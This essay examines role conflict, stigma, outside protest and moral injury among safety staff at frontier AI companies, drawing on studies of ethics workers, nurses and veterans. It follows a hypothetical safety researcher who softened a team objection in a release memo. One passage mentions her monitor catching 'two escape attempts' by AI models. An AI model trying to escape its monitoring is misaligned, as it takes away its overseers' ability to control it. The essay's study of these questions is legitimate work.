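Role conflict and moral distress can each occur without the other. A secretary whose two bosses both want their letters typed first has role conflict but no moral distress. Ruth could feel moral distress without role conflict if everyone she deals with wanted a release that only she thought was wrong.

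Safety staff seem especially prone to role conflict because they work inside a company partly on behalf of people outside it. If Ruth asks for three more weeks, colleagues who have promised customers a launch may see her as an obstacle. If she approves the release, critics may say that her job is to make it look safe. If she wins the delay, the company will probably keep it confidential, so her critics won't know that she slowed the launch, though her colleagues will.

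The closest research is about people who promote ethics at technology companies. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable logics and unresolvable tensions* quotes Jacob Metcalf, who studies these staff, as saying that they "translate between broader societal pressure and actual corporate governance practices". According to Data & Society (2020), Metcalf and Emanuel Moss found that the staff don't resolve the tensions in their work, because their job is to navigate them.

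### Arguments, criticism, sanctions and threats

Suppose a colleague tells Ruth that her monitor raises so many false alarms that engineers have started to ignore it. She can check that argument. But when her friend tells her that she is helping a company gamble with strangers' lives, he is making a moral criticism. He may be right, and she can't settle the question by running the monitor more times.

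If a safety employee's colleagues stop asking her to lunch, or her friend stops inviting her to his parties, they are imposing a social sanction. This makes her opinion harder to hold but gives her no reason to think it false. An anonymous message with a photograph of her front door is intimidation, and it would be wrong even if everything the sender believed about AI were true.

One conversation can combine several of these. The manager who decides Ruth's bonus may also have a good argument for releasing the model. Ruth should take the argument seriously, but if she changes her mind, she might ask herself whether the same argument from an intern would have persuaded her.

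### Studies of ethics staff

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most were responsible for ethics as part of their jobs, and the others had made it a personal mission. Nearly all said that outside pressure was a main reason their roles existed. Critics who say such staff only make their companies look ethical may therefore have helped create the roles they criticize.

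The interviewees had to bring that pressure into companies that judged success by growth and revenue. A senior research leader said that an ethics process must not be a "massive roadblock that adds no value", because people would ignore it. An engineer admitted that "the appearance of effort matters more than results" in some cases. Engineers on Twitter tried to troll one woman who spoke at conferences about where her industry had gone wrong. She wanted an ethical race to the top, much as Anthropic's founders later wanted one for safety.

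*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 study of similar staff, based on 25 interviews. Four were with people who worked in machine learning but not on ethics. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements, so the people with the worst experiences may be missing.

Most product teams were agreeable. One interviewee, Sam, said that "no one was antagonistic", only under pressure to launch. But ethics staff usually couldn't require changes, so they had to persuade teams to make them, often late in a project. Companies measured revenue and user numbers, which made it hard to show the value of preventing harm. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on. An intern named James had three bosses in three months.

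Kate, another interviewee, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help make a better product. This approach probably works, but only for problems whose solution improves the product. A safety researcher who thinks a company shouldn't release a model at all can't easily present that as a way to improve the product.

Dave had started the ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and "basically need to be the whistle-blower", with no protection. He also thought companies often gave this responsibility to people too junior to make such decisions. His account resembles moral distress, but he was describing a situation he expected and left to avoid.

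Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at the company. The sample is too small to establish much, but ethics staff may more commonly be ignored than attacked.

Later research mostly supports these two studies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. In several studies, practitioners met resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The review describes understaffing as a major cause of burnout. It also reports progress, including dedicated jobs, internal audits and oversight boards with clearer powers.

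The number of studies reporting a complaint doesn't show how many workers share it. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and a complaint from one participant could be enough for a study to count. The reviewers had also written some of the studies. Still, similar complaints from so many companies over six years are hard to dismiss.

These studies rely mostly on people who already care about ethics. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that researchers know much less about colleagues who face ethical problems in their everyday work but have not volunteered to lead on them. Those colleagues could explain why they resist. Some may be indifferent, and others may have had a sensible objection that the ethics specialist remembers as obstruction.

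It is uncertain how much of this applies to safety staff at frontier AI companies, because the studies are mainly about fairness, privacy and explaining what models do. Frontier companies describe safety as central to their purpose, and some make dangerous-capability tests a condition of release, so Ruth may have more authority than Dave had. But the product she can delay is also much more valuable, which gives her colleagues a stronger reason to want it released on time.

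### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

More than 700 of OpenAI's approximately 770 employees signed the letter that helped bring Sam Altman back to the company. This is the best-known case of nearly all staff at a frontier AI company taking the same position.

Employees had a lot of money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Business Insider later reported, citing an employee, that some staff had felt pressure to sign and that longtime colleagues had phoned people late on a Sunday night. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in 2024 that staff had been afraid to oppose him, though she had an obvious interest in that explanation. The board had also told employees very little about why it acted, so many could sincerely have thought it was being reckless.

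About 91 percent of the staff signed the letter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of those who really wanted Altman back signed it. If half of those with doubts also signed, then about 91 percent of the staff wanted him back. But if 85 percent of the doubters signed, only 60 percent of the staff wanted him back. An outsider can't tell from the signatures alone which is closer to the truth, because they don't show how many people signed despite their doubts.

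The first few people to sign the letter took a risk, since it might have failed and left their names on a short list. Someone who signed after 600 others took very little risk, and by then a missing name was easier to notice. A late signature is therefore weaker evidence of what the signer believed.

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. His participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. They conformed much less often when one other person gave the right answer, or when they could write their answers privately. A secret ballot at OpenAI would have been more informative for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Asch's participants could see that the answer was wrong, while OpenAI's employees had to make a difficult judgment with little information.

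Signing the letter also doesn't show that safety staff had stopped caring about safety. A worried researcher could have signed because she thought moving everyone to Microsoft would leave the models under weaker oversight. Ilya Sutskever had voted to remove Altman, then signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the board's actions. The reasons people didn't sign are just as unclear. Some may have objected, while others may have been asleep or worried about a work visa.

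Few people seem to have been willing to stay off the list, whatever their reasons. That is enough to concern a safety researcher who expects to disagree with her company when billions of dollars depend on the outcome.

### Marches and hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) quotes his appeal to the company's "management, directors and employees", with no exception for safety staff, to stop actions that he said were harming society. He lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter, and neither company responded.

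Reichstadter objects to the lack of consent as well as the danger. In Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*, he says that none of the companies has a right to be "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, agrees that they have no such right, but the two disagree about what a person should do while companies impose the risk anyway.

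Trazzi later organized marches. In March 2026, nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reports that hundreds gathered on 11 July and marched from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) puts the number at about 400, including people who worked in AI. It also reports that Trazzi led chants of expletives, though not threats, against Altman and Dario Amodei.

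The organizers demanded only that the chief executive of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if all the others credibly did the same. "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop," Trazzi told the crowd. The organizers were accepting the companies' own claim that nobody can safely stop alone, and asking them to act on it. A safety researcher could support the demand without resigning or calling her colleagues wicked. The march's website notes that when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis in January about a collective pause, he answered "I think so."

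The protests after Anthropic's stock market listing in November had a narrower target. In Africanews' *US* (2026), the signs read "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and the crowd called for human control. On 23 November Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside the company's headquarters. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was still there on day ten.

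Callender wants much more than the marchers did. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he wants Anthropic to stop training and developing AI and to spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He has also asked the company to warn users directly about its product. Meeting these demands would leave the company with hardly any business. He may think the danger requires all of this, but a sympathetic employee couldn't present the list to her manager as a proposal.

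A hunger strike is an odd kind of pressure because it threatens only the person fasting. Callender is open about his purpose, saying in Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days." Someone who walks past him every morning may feel responsible for his hunger. She can reasonably answer that he chose to fast and can stop. But it would be a mistake to use that answer to avoid his argument, because his hunger doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

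### Violence and threats

Police say a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026 and set fire to a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". The attack injured nobody. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, according to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026).

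The allegations against the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home are still unproven. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the defendant's mental health. Investigators say he carried an anti-AI document that referred to "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

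PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, said he had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another critic of the AI companies, condemned the attack.

In November 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group that Reichstadter helped found. Security staff advised employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence.

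The alleged threats to people inside OpenAI's offices would have applied to safety researchers as much as anyone else there. But searches found no confirmed attack on safety staff because of their safety work, and nobody seems to have counted threats against them.

In FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, Altman accepts that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asks people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". That is a generous response from someone whose house had just been attacked, but it is unclear which rhetoric should change. If voicing fear of extinction were incitement, Evan Hubinger and other safety staff who have done so would be guilty too. Marches, hunger strikes and alarming forecasts are lawful, and the people behind them aren't responsible for an arsonist's actions just because they share one of his beliefs.

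### Safety-washing

Critics accuse the companies of safety-washing, or using safety work to make a dangerous business look responsible. This is one of Remmelt Ellen's reasons for thinking safety researchers at these companies do harm, while Holly Elmore worries more about how the job affects the researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which denied their product was dangerous. AI executives instead use the danger as a reason to build the technology first.

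Some critics trace the pattern back to OpenAI before 2021. Dario Amodei and others who cared about safety wanted language models good enough for people to give them meaningful feedback. The same group did much of the work of scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Amodei argued that OpenAI should get ahead to have time to make the models safe. Critics say this sped up the race, because Google didn't fully commit to such models until ChatGPT appeared. If they are right, concern for safety was one reason the race sped up. But most current safety staff joined much later and had no part in those decisions.

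The charge is easy to make unfalsifiable, because critics can treat a company's silence about danger as concealment and its warnings as advertising. They therefore need evidence from what the company does. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that "there's a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about the benefits of AI than about its downsides. Another former employee said that communications, policy and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. If a company publishes favorable results and holds back unfavorable ones, its research will mislead the public even when the researchers are sincere and their findings are accurate.

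These are former employees' recollections of one company. The company could easily test them by counting the favorable and unfavorable safety findings its staff submitted for publication in a year, and how many of each it published. Outsiders can't do this because they never see the rejected drafts.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested a more technical version of the charge. They found that scores on many supposed tests of safety rise with a model's general ability, so a company could build a more powerful model and report the higher scores as progress on safety. This doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive, but it gives a safety researcher good reason to check whether general ability explains a higher score before she lets her company announce it.

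A researcher may do honest work that her company uses dishonestly. To answer a critic, she would need to name a release that her work delayed or changed. Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Her best evidence may therefore be confidential, and her critic can fairly say that he can't verify her account.

### What stigma may do to safety staff

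The sociologist Everett Hughes used the term "dirty work" for jobs that people want done but look down on. In *"How Can You Do It?"* (1999), Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner divided the stigma into physical, social and moral kinds. A garbage collector handles dirt, a prison guard works with people whom others despise, and a casino manager does something that many people think is wrong.

Ashforth and Kreiner argue that people in jobs that outsiders look down on often think well of themselves, because the contempt can draw them together. The group then helps its members see the work differently. They may emphasize its purpose, as when an undertaker says that he helps the grieving. They may give more weight to the parts they are proud of, or focus on the pay and the technical skill. They also learn to discount critics as ignorant or hypocritical, and to compare themselves with people in worse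 jobs.

Safety staff could do all of this. Ruth's team might say that they protect the public, think more about the two escape attempts that her monitor caught than about the company's next model, and discount the protesters as people who have never trained a model. They might also compare themselves with the staff of a less careful company. Each of these thoughts could be true. The theory explains why people under attack would find them attractive, but Ruth can't use it to decide whether to believe them.

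The comparison with dirty work has limits, because most people would be impressed to hear that someone earns a great deal of money making AI safer. Ashforth and Kreiner expect high prestige to shield workers from stigma, which makes them less dependent on a close-knit group. The contempt for safety staff comes mostly from a small community, but many of the staff belong to it. Transformer says it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco area without close friends, coworkers or lovers at their own organization or a frontier company. A researcher in such a community may lose old friends if she falls out with her critics, or newer friends at work if she agrees with them.

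People also take criticism differently depending on who makes it. In experiments by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues in 2002, Australians who read criticism of Australians were less defensive when the critic was Australian, even though the words were the same. By analogy, a safety researcher may dismiss criticism from a protester that she would consider from a colleague. A former colleague such as Jacob Coxon is a harder case, because his listeners can decide whether he still counts as one of them.

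Some people will leave instead. Research on dirty work is less informative about them because it usually studies people who are still in the job. In 2007 Ashforth, Kreiner and two colleagues interviewed managers in 18 dirty-work occupations. People who stay long enough to become managers have presumably found a way to live with the stigma, so their accounts may make the stigma look easier to live with than it is. Coxon's published statements don't show whether outside critics contributed to his decision to leave.

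### Whether outside pressure helps internal dissent

Outside pressure seems to help when it gives employees an argument they can use inside the company. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often won support by pointing to current or expected regulation. Explanations of how models worked also got more attention once customers asked for them. Ruth can tell an executive that a regulator will want to see the missing tests, and he can agree without admitting that she was right about the ethics. A specific demand from protesters might work similarly if it had wide support outside the company.

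The same review reports that if staff justify ethics work only as a way to protect profits or reputation, companies may do just enough of it to look good. A researcher who has spent years telling her managers that safety is good for business will be in a weak position to argue for safety work that doesn't help the business.

Pressure can also silence people. After an attack on her employer, a researcher who shares the protesters' fears may worry that colleagues will take her for an ally of the attacker. Security staff may watch more closely for leaks. Even lawful criticism can make a group unite against its critics, especially if it seems to condemn everyone at the company. When two academics published an online checklist that urged AI researchers to set moral red lines and use less comforting words for their work, one reader felt himself "becoming biased against the viewpoint", although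 he didn't work on making models more powerful. Another reader thought the checklist was fair, so the same criticism may make some employees more resistant while encouraging others.

Research on protest suggests that tactics may matter. In experiments by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2020), extreme tactics such as blocking highways reduced support for a movement, partly because people found it harder to identify with the protesters. Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) found that a group with radical tactics could increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement by making it look reasonable in comparison. Both effects could occur at an AI company. An angry blockade might make employees dislike the activists and also make Ruth's request for three more weeks sound modest. But these experiments measured the opinions of members of the public, who, unlike employees, had no shares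 in the company and no manager there to answer to.

Nobody seems to have measured how protests or public criticism affect what staff at AI companies say to their managers. A company could find out fairly cheaply. Callender is striking outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the company also has staff in London who don't walk past him. If Anthropic anonymously surveyed both groups every month about how often they had raised a safety concern and how often they had kept one to themselves, a change in San Francisco alone would be decent evidence that the strike was having an effect.

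## Repair after moral injury

In July, Ruth's team softened "we object" to "remaining concerns", and the company released the model. If Ruth suggested the softer wording and was ashamed of it by winter, a friend might tell her she did everything she could. She would know this wasn't true, because she could have left the sentence alone, so his reassurance would mostly convince her that he didn't understand.

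Therapists can also mistake accurate self-blame for a distorted belief. In *When Self-Blame Is Rational and Appropriate*, Gray, Nash and Litz (2017) warned that the questioning used in cognitive processing therapy, a standard treatment for PTSD, does little for accurate self-blame. Such questioning can still help a medic who thinks he killed a man whom nobody could have saved. *Correcting misperceptions about cognitive processing therapy* replied in defense of the therapy that it doesn't assume guilt is mistaken and remains suitable for people whose self-blame is accurate.

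The defenders have a point if the therapist is trying to assess blame accurately rather than remove it. Ruth's judgment of herself is partly correct. The executive had already set the date, so stronger words might not have delayed the release. But anyone who reads the memo will think the team had no objection, and she is to blame for that.

*Moral injury prevention and intervention* (Williamson, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients with moral injury say existing treatments don't fully address their symptoms. It also cites a worry that prolonged exposure, in which a patient revisits a frightening memory until it becomes less frightening, may make guilt and shame worse.

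### Feeling better and putting things right

A prescription might help Ruth sleep again, but the memo would still be misleading. She might also forgive herself, which would mean accepting that she misled people but no longer treating that as the whole truth about her. Williamson and colleagues describe a trial of a six-hour workbook on self-forgiveness for university students who had wronged someone. The students condemned themselves less afterwards, but the reported results don't cover the people they had wronged.

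To make amends, Ruth would have to do something for the people she misled, such as writing to tell the executive that the July memo understated her team's view. Separately, the company could change the conditions that led to the wrong by forbidding anyone to soften an objection after the team has agreed on it. Otherwise another tired researcher may do the same thing.

In *Moral Repair* (2006), Margaret Urban Walker focuses on the victims of a wrong. In her account, people can rely on one another because they expect others to respect shared standards and to answer for it when they don't. A serious wrong damages that trust, and the victim may lose hope that the standards mean anything. Moral repair restores enough trust and hope for people to live by those standards together. The wrongdoer usually has to admit the wrong and make amends, and other people have to confirm that the victim is right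 to resent it.

Walker's book opens with Paulina Salas, a character in a play by Ariel Dorfman. Agents of a military government kidnapped, raped and tortured her. Her husband has agreed to head an official inquiry into the government's crimes, but it will cover only cases that ended in death, so nobody will officially tell Paulina that the agents wronged her. In a review of the book, Wilburn (2007) quotes Walker's description of repair as "an unavoidable human task", since people will always wrong one another.

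By this standard, the soldier at the checkpoint could recover completely in therapy while the relatives of the family in the car were still waiting for an apology and moral repair had hardly begun.

### Adaptive disclosure

Adaptive disclosure, a therapy that Litz and others developed for service members, includes planning amends. *Adaptive Disclosure* (Darnell, Vannini and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, which takes six 90-minute sessions.

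In the first session, the soldier and the therapist agree on goals, such as holding his brother's baby. In the next four sessions, he works on the shooting. He describes it aloud, and while the memory is still painful, the therapist asks what he thinks it means about him. He then chooses someone whose moral judgment he trusts and who would want the best for him, perhaps his grandfather, and confesses to that person in his imagination. Afterwards, he speaks that person's reply himself.

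*A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning* (Litz, Yeterian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the person the patient imagines is often alarmed and disappointed. The imagined person also tells the patient to repair what he can, and reminds him that he has done good and can do more. If the injury came from a commander's betrayal, the imagined person tends to share the patient's anger but wants the patient to let some goodness back into his life.

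The soldier's homework is to act on the reply. He can't bring the family back and may never find their relatives, so he might volunteer with refugees instead. In the last session, he and the therapist review what he has learned and plan what comes next.

In what Litz and colleagues call a "yes–and" approach, the therapist accepts that the soldier feels responsible, then asks what he can do now. They contrast it with "yes–but" approaches, which tend to explain the act by its circumstances.

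The patient supplies both sides of the conversation, so a man who has persuaded himself that he did nothing wrong may imagine a lenient grandfather. The therapist can challenge this only if she notices it.

### Trials in veterans

The first trial of adaptive disclosure had 44 Marines and sailors and no comparison group. Their PTSD and depression improved considerably, though some might have improved without treatment. A second trial, with 122 Marines and sailors, compared adaptive disclosure with cognitive processing therapy. Darnell and colleagues report that 41 percent of those who finished adaptive disclosure improved or recovered, as did 45 percent of those who finished cognitive processing therapy. Adaptive disclosure therefore seems about as effective as an established therapy.

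Litz and colleagues then tested an enhanced version on 174 veterans of the wars after 11 September 2001, all of whom had PTSD related to moral injury or a traumatic loss. It lasts 12 sessions and adds letters of confession, a letter in which the patient writes the moral authority's reply, meditation on compassion, and a plan of daily activities for healing and repair. The comparison group had 12 sessions of present-centered therapy, in which the therapist helps with current problems and doesn't discuss the trauma.

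Both groups improved. The enhanced therapy had a small advantage in functioning at work, with friends and at home (a standardized difference of 0.15) and a somewhat larger one in PTSD symptoms (0.39). Among veterans with enough data, 57 percent of the enhanced therapy group had probably recovered their functioning by the end, compared with 36 percent of the other group.

Litz and colleagues say these advantages didn't last, but their averages leave this uncertain. Six months later, the veterans who returned still averaged 11.2 for disability after the enhanced therapy and 15.7 after the other therapy (lower is better). However, about half of the veterans weren't assessed then, so the gap might be due to differences in who returned.

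A bigger limitation for anyone interested in moral injury is that Litz and colleagues didn't measure it as an outcome in the trial. No suitable scale existed when they planned the study. The same therapists also delivered both treatments and may have put more effort into the one they preferred. Health.mil's *Adaptive Disclosure for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026), a US military fact sheet, concludes there isn't enough evidence to recommend for or against the therapy as a front-line treatment for PTSD.

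A newer trial, *Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War* (Maguen, Gloria and colleagues, 2026), did measure moral injury. It studied 100 veterans with PTSD who were distressed about killing or felt responsible for a death. One group had a therapy built around acceptance, self-forgiveness and moral repair, and the other had present-centered therapy. The first group improved more in PTSD, moral injury and daily functioning (a standardized difference of 0.51 for functioning), but not in overall quality of life. *Treating Moral Injury* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the PTSD gains were still there six months later.

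This trial is the best evidence so far that a therapy aimed at guilt over killing can help more than general support, though 98 of the 100 veterans were men. Before the trial came out, Williamson and colleagues found no gold-standard treatment for moral injury. Most of the studies they reviewed were small and focused on the military.

### Help for nurses and doctors

Hospitals have mostly tried to reduce moral distress in other ways. A nurse who thinks Mr. J's treatment is cruel can request an ethics consultation, in which an ethicist or a committee discusses it with her and the physician. Training in moral resilience is meant to help her keep her integrity and her health when she can't change the treatment. *The new frontline* reports that among health workers exposed to morally distressing events during the pandemic, those with more moral resilience tended to be less distressed, but this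 doesn't show that training can make people more resilient.

Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals*, found 32 studies of such efforts. Thirteen were about education, nine about ethics discussions or consultations, and only two about resilience or mindfulness. Twenty-one measured moral distress directly and gave usable results:

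| Reported change in moral distress | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Significant reduction | 8 |
| No significant change | 8 |
| Mixed | 4 |
| Increase | 1 |

Five of the eight reductions came from studies with no comparison group. A nurse who joins a program in her worst month will probably feel better a few months later whatever the program does. Two of the four randomized trials also reported a reduction, but the only trial that randomized whole groups of staff found no change.

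Many critics object that these programs train nurses without addressing the cause of their distress. Only one of the 32 studies mainly tried to remove the cause, through a policy that let nurses request palliative care consultations themselves. If a hospital teaches nurses deep breathing but keeps the rule that distresses them, the training may even make it easier for the hospital to keep that rule.

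One reply is that the nurse may need both. She has to care for Mr. J tonight, a new policy may take a year, and some patients will die badly under any policy. Learning to argue her case may also help her get the policy changed. Lang-Illievich and colleagues found that programs that aimed to strengthen staff members' power to act were more likely to address causes. This hints that the two are connected, but they treat it only as a hypothesis.

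The reply is right, but a hospital can use it to justify buying the course while postponing the policy change. The evidence for changing policies is also limited. The palliative care policy wasn't among the interventions with a reported reduction in distress, and the review left out changes such as better staffing unless somebody had linked them to moral distress.

### Repair while the work continues

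Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on safety staff, so applying them to Ruth means relying on evidence from veterans and nurses. The soldier left the checkpoint years ago, but Ruth will help prepare another release on Monday. And the catastrophe she fears hasn't happened, so there are no victims she could apologize to.

Williamson and colleagues think treatment should ideally wait until the person no longer faces the situation that caused the injury. Their example is a prison officer who is still being harassed by colleagues and may get through his shifts by not thinking about it. Ruth's position is less harsh, but her guilt may still be useful while she can act on it. If a therapist relieved it and nothing else changed, she might find it easier to soften the next memo.

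The imagined conversation would also work better for some of Ruth's worries than for others. Almost anyone she respects would say she shouldn't have misled people in the memo. But if she confesses to having joined the company, her grandmother might tell her to resign and her old professor might tell her to stay, so she could get either answer by choosing whom to imagine.

Unlike the soldier, Ruth can still help prevent the harm she fears. But she may come to count her ordinary job as amends. If she believes every monitor she builds makes up for the release it helped to clear, she can continue indefinitely without changing anything. Amends should probably include something her job didn't already require, such as correcting the July memo at some risk to her next promotion.

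Moving to another team may help her feel better quickly, and it would make sense if she no longer trusts herself under deadlines. But the memo would remain uncorrected, and someone less experienced might write the next one. A transfer also wouldn't help if she objects to the whole company, which is why Jacob Coxon decided against moving to safety work at Anthropic.

Ruth could instead object to a particular task, as nurses sometimes do when they refuse an assignment on grounds of conscience. She could tell her manager in writing, well before the next release, that she will test the model but won't sign a report that understates the team's objections. This deals directly with what she did wrong and lets her keep doing the work she believes in. Refusing the testing itself would be a mistake if it left the model less well tested.

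Refusing to sign would keep Ruth from being complicit, but a colleague may sign instead, leaving the public no safer. Her refusal would achieve more if the company had to record it and show it to the board, or if any tester could call in an outside evaluator without a manager's permission, much as the nurses could call in palliative care. Those rules would also change the conditions her colleagues work under.

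Public acknowledgment comes closest to Walker's idea of repair, because members of the public bear the risk and have a claim to hear about it. Confidentiality may keep Ruth from naming the release. She might be able to say she has helped release models she thought weren't ready, but that gives listeners little to act on. Williamson and colleagues warn that an organization may do more harm if it claims to have "learnt" from an event without making the recommended changes, and that staff may see this as another betrayal. Similarly, a researcher who confesses every year but keeps signing misleading reports would deserve suspicion.

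Leaving would end Ruth's part in future releases, and a therapist could then treat the memo as something in the past. But leaving wouldn't correct the memo, and some soldiers begin to suffer only after they leave the military. She should also be careful about resigning to punish herself. Maguen told Angelo that veterans in her trial had sabotaged their own lives for years because they felt they "did not deserve to be happy". Giving up her unvested shares to make herself suffer would slightly enrich the other shareholders without helping anyone she wronged.

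She should probably start by correcting the July memo and refusing to sign another like it. If her manager suppresses the correction, she will have a much stronger reason to leave. If she has come to think that the company shouldn't be building these models at all, refusing to sign one report won't repair much, and she would do better to resign and use what she knows somewhere else, perhaps by testing models for a government.
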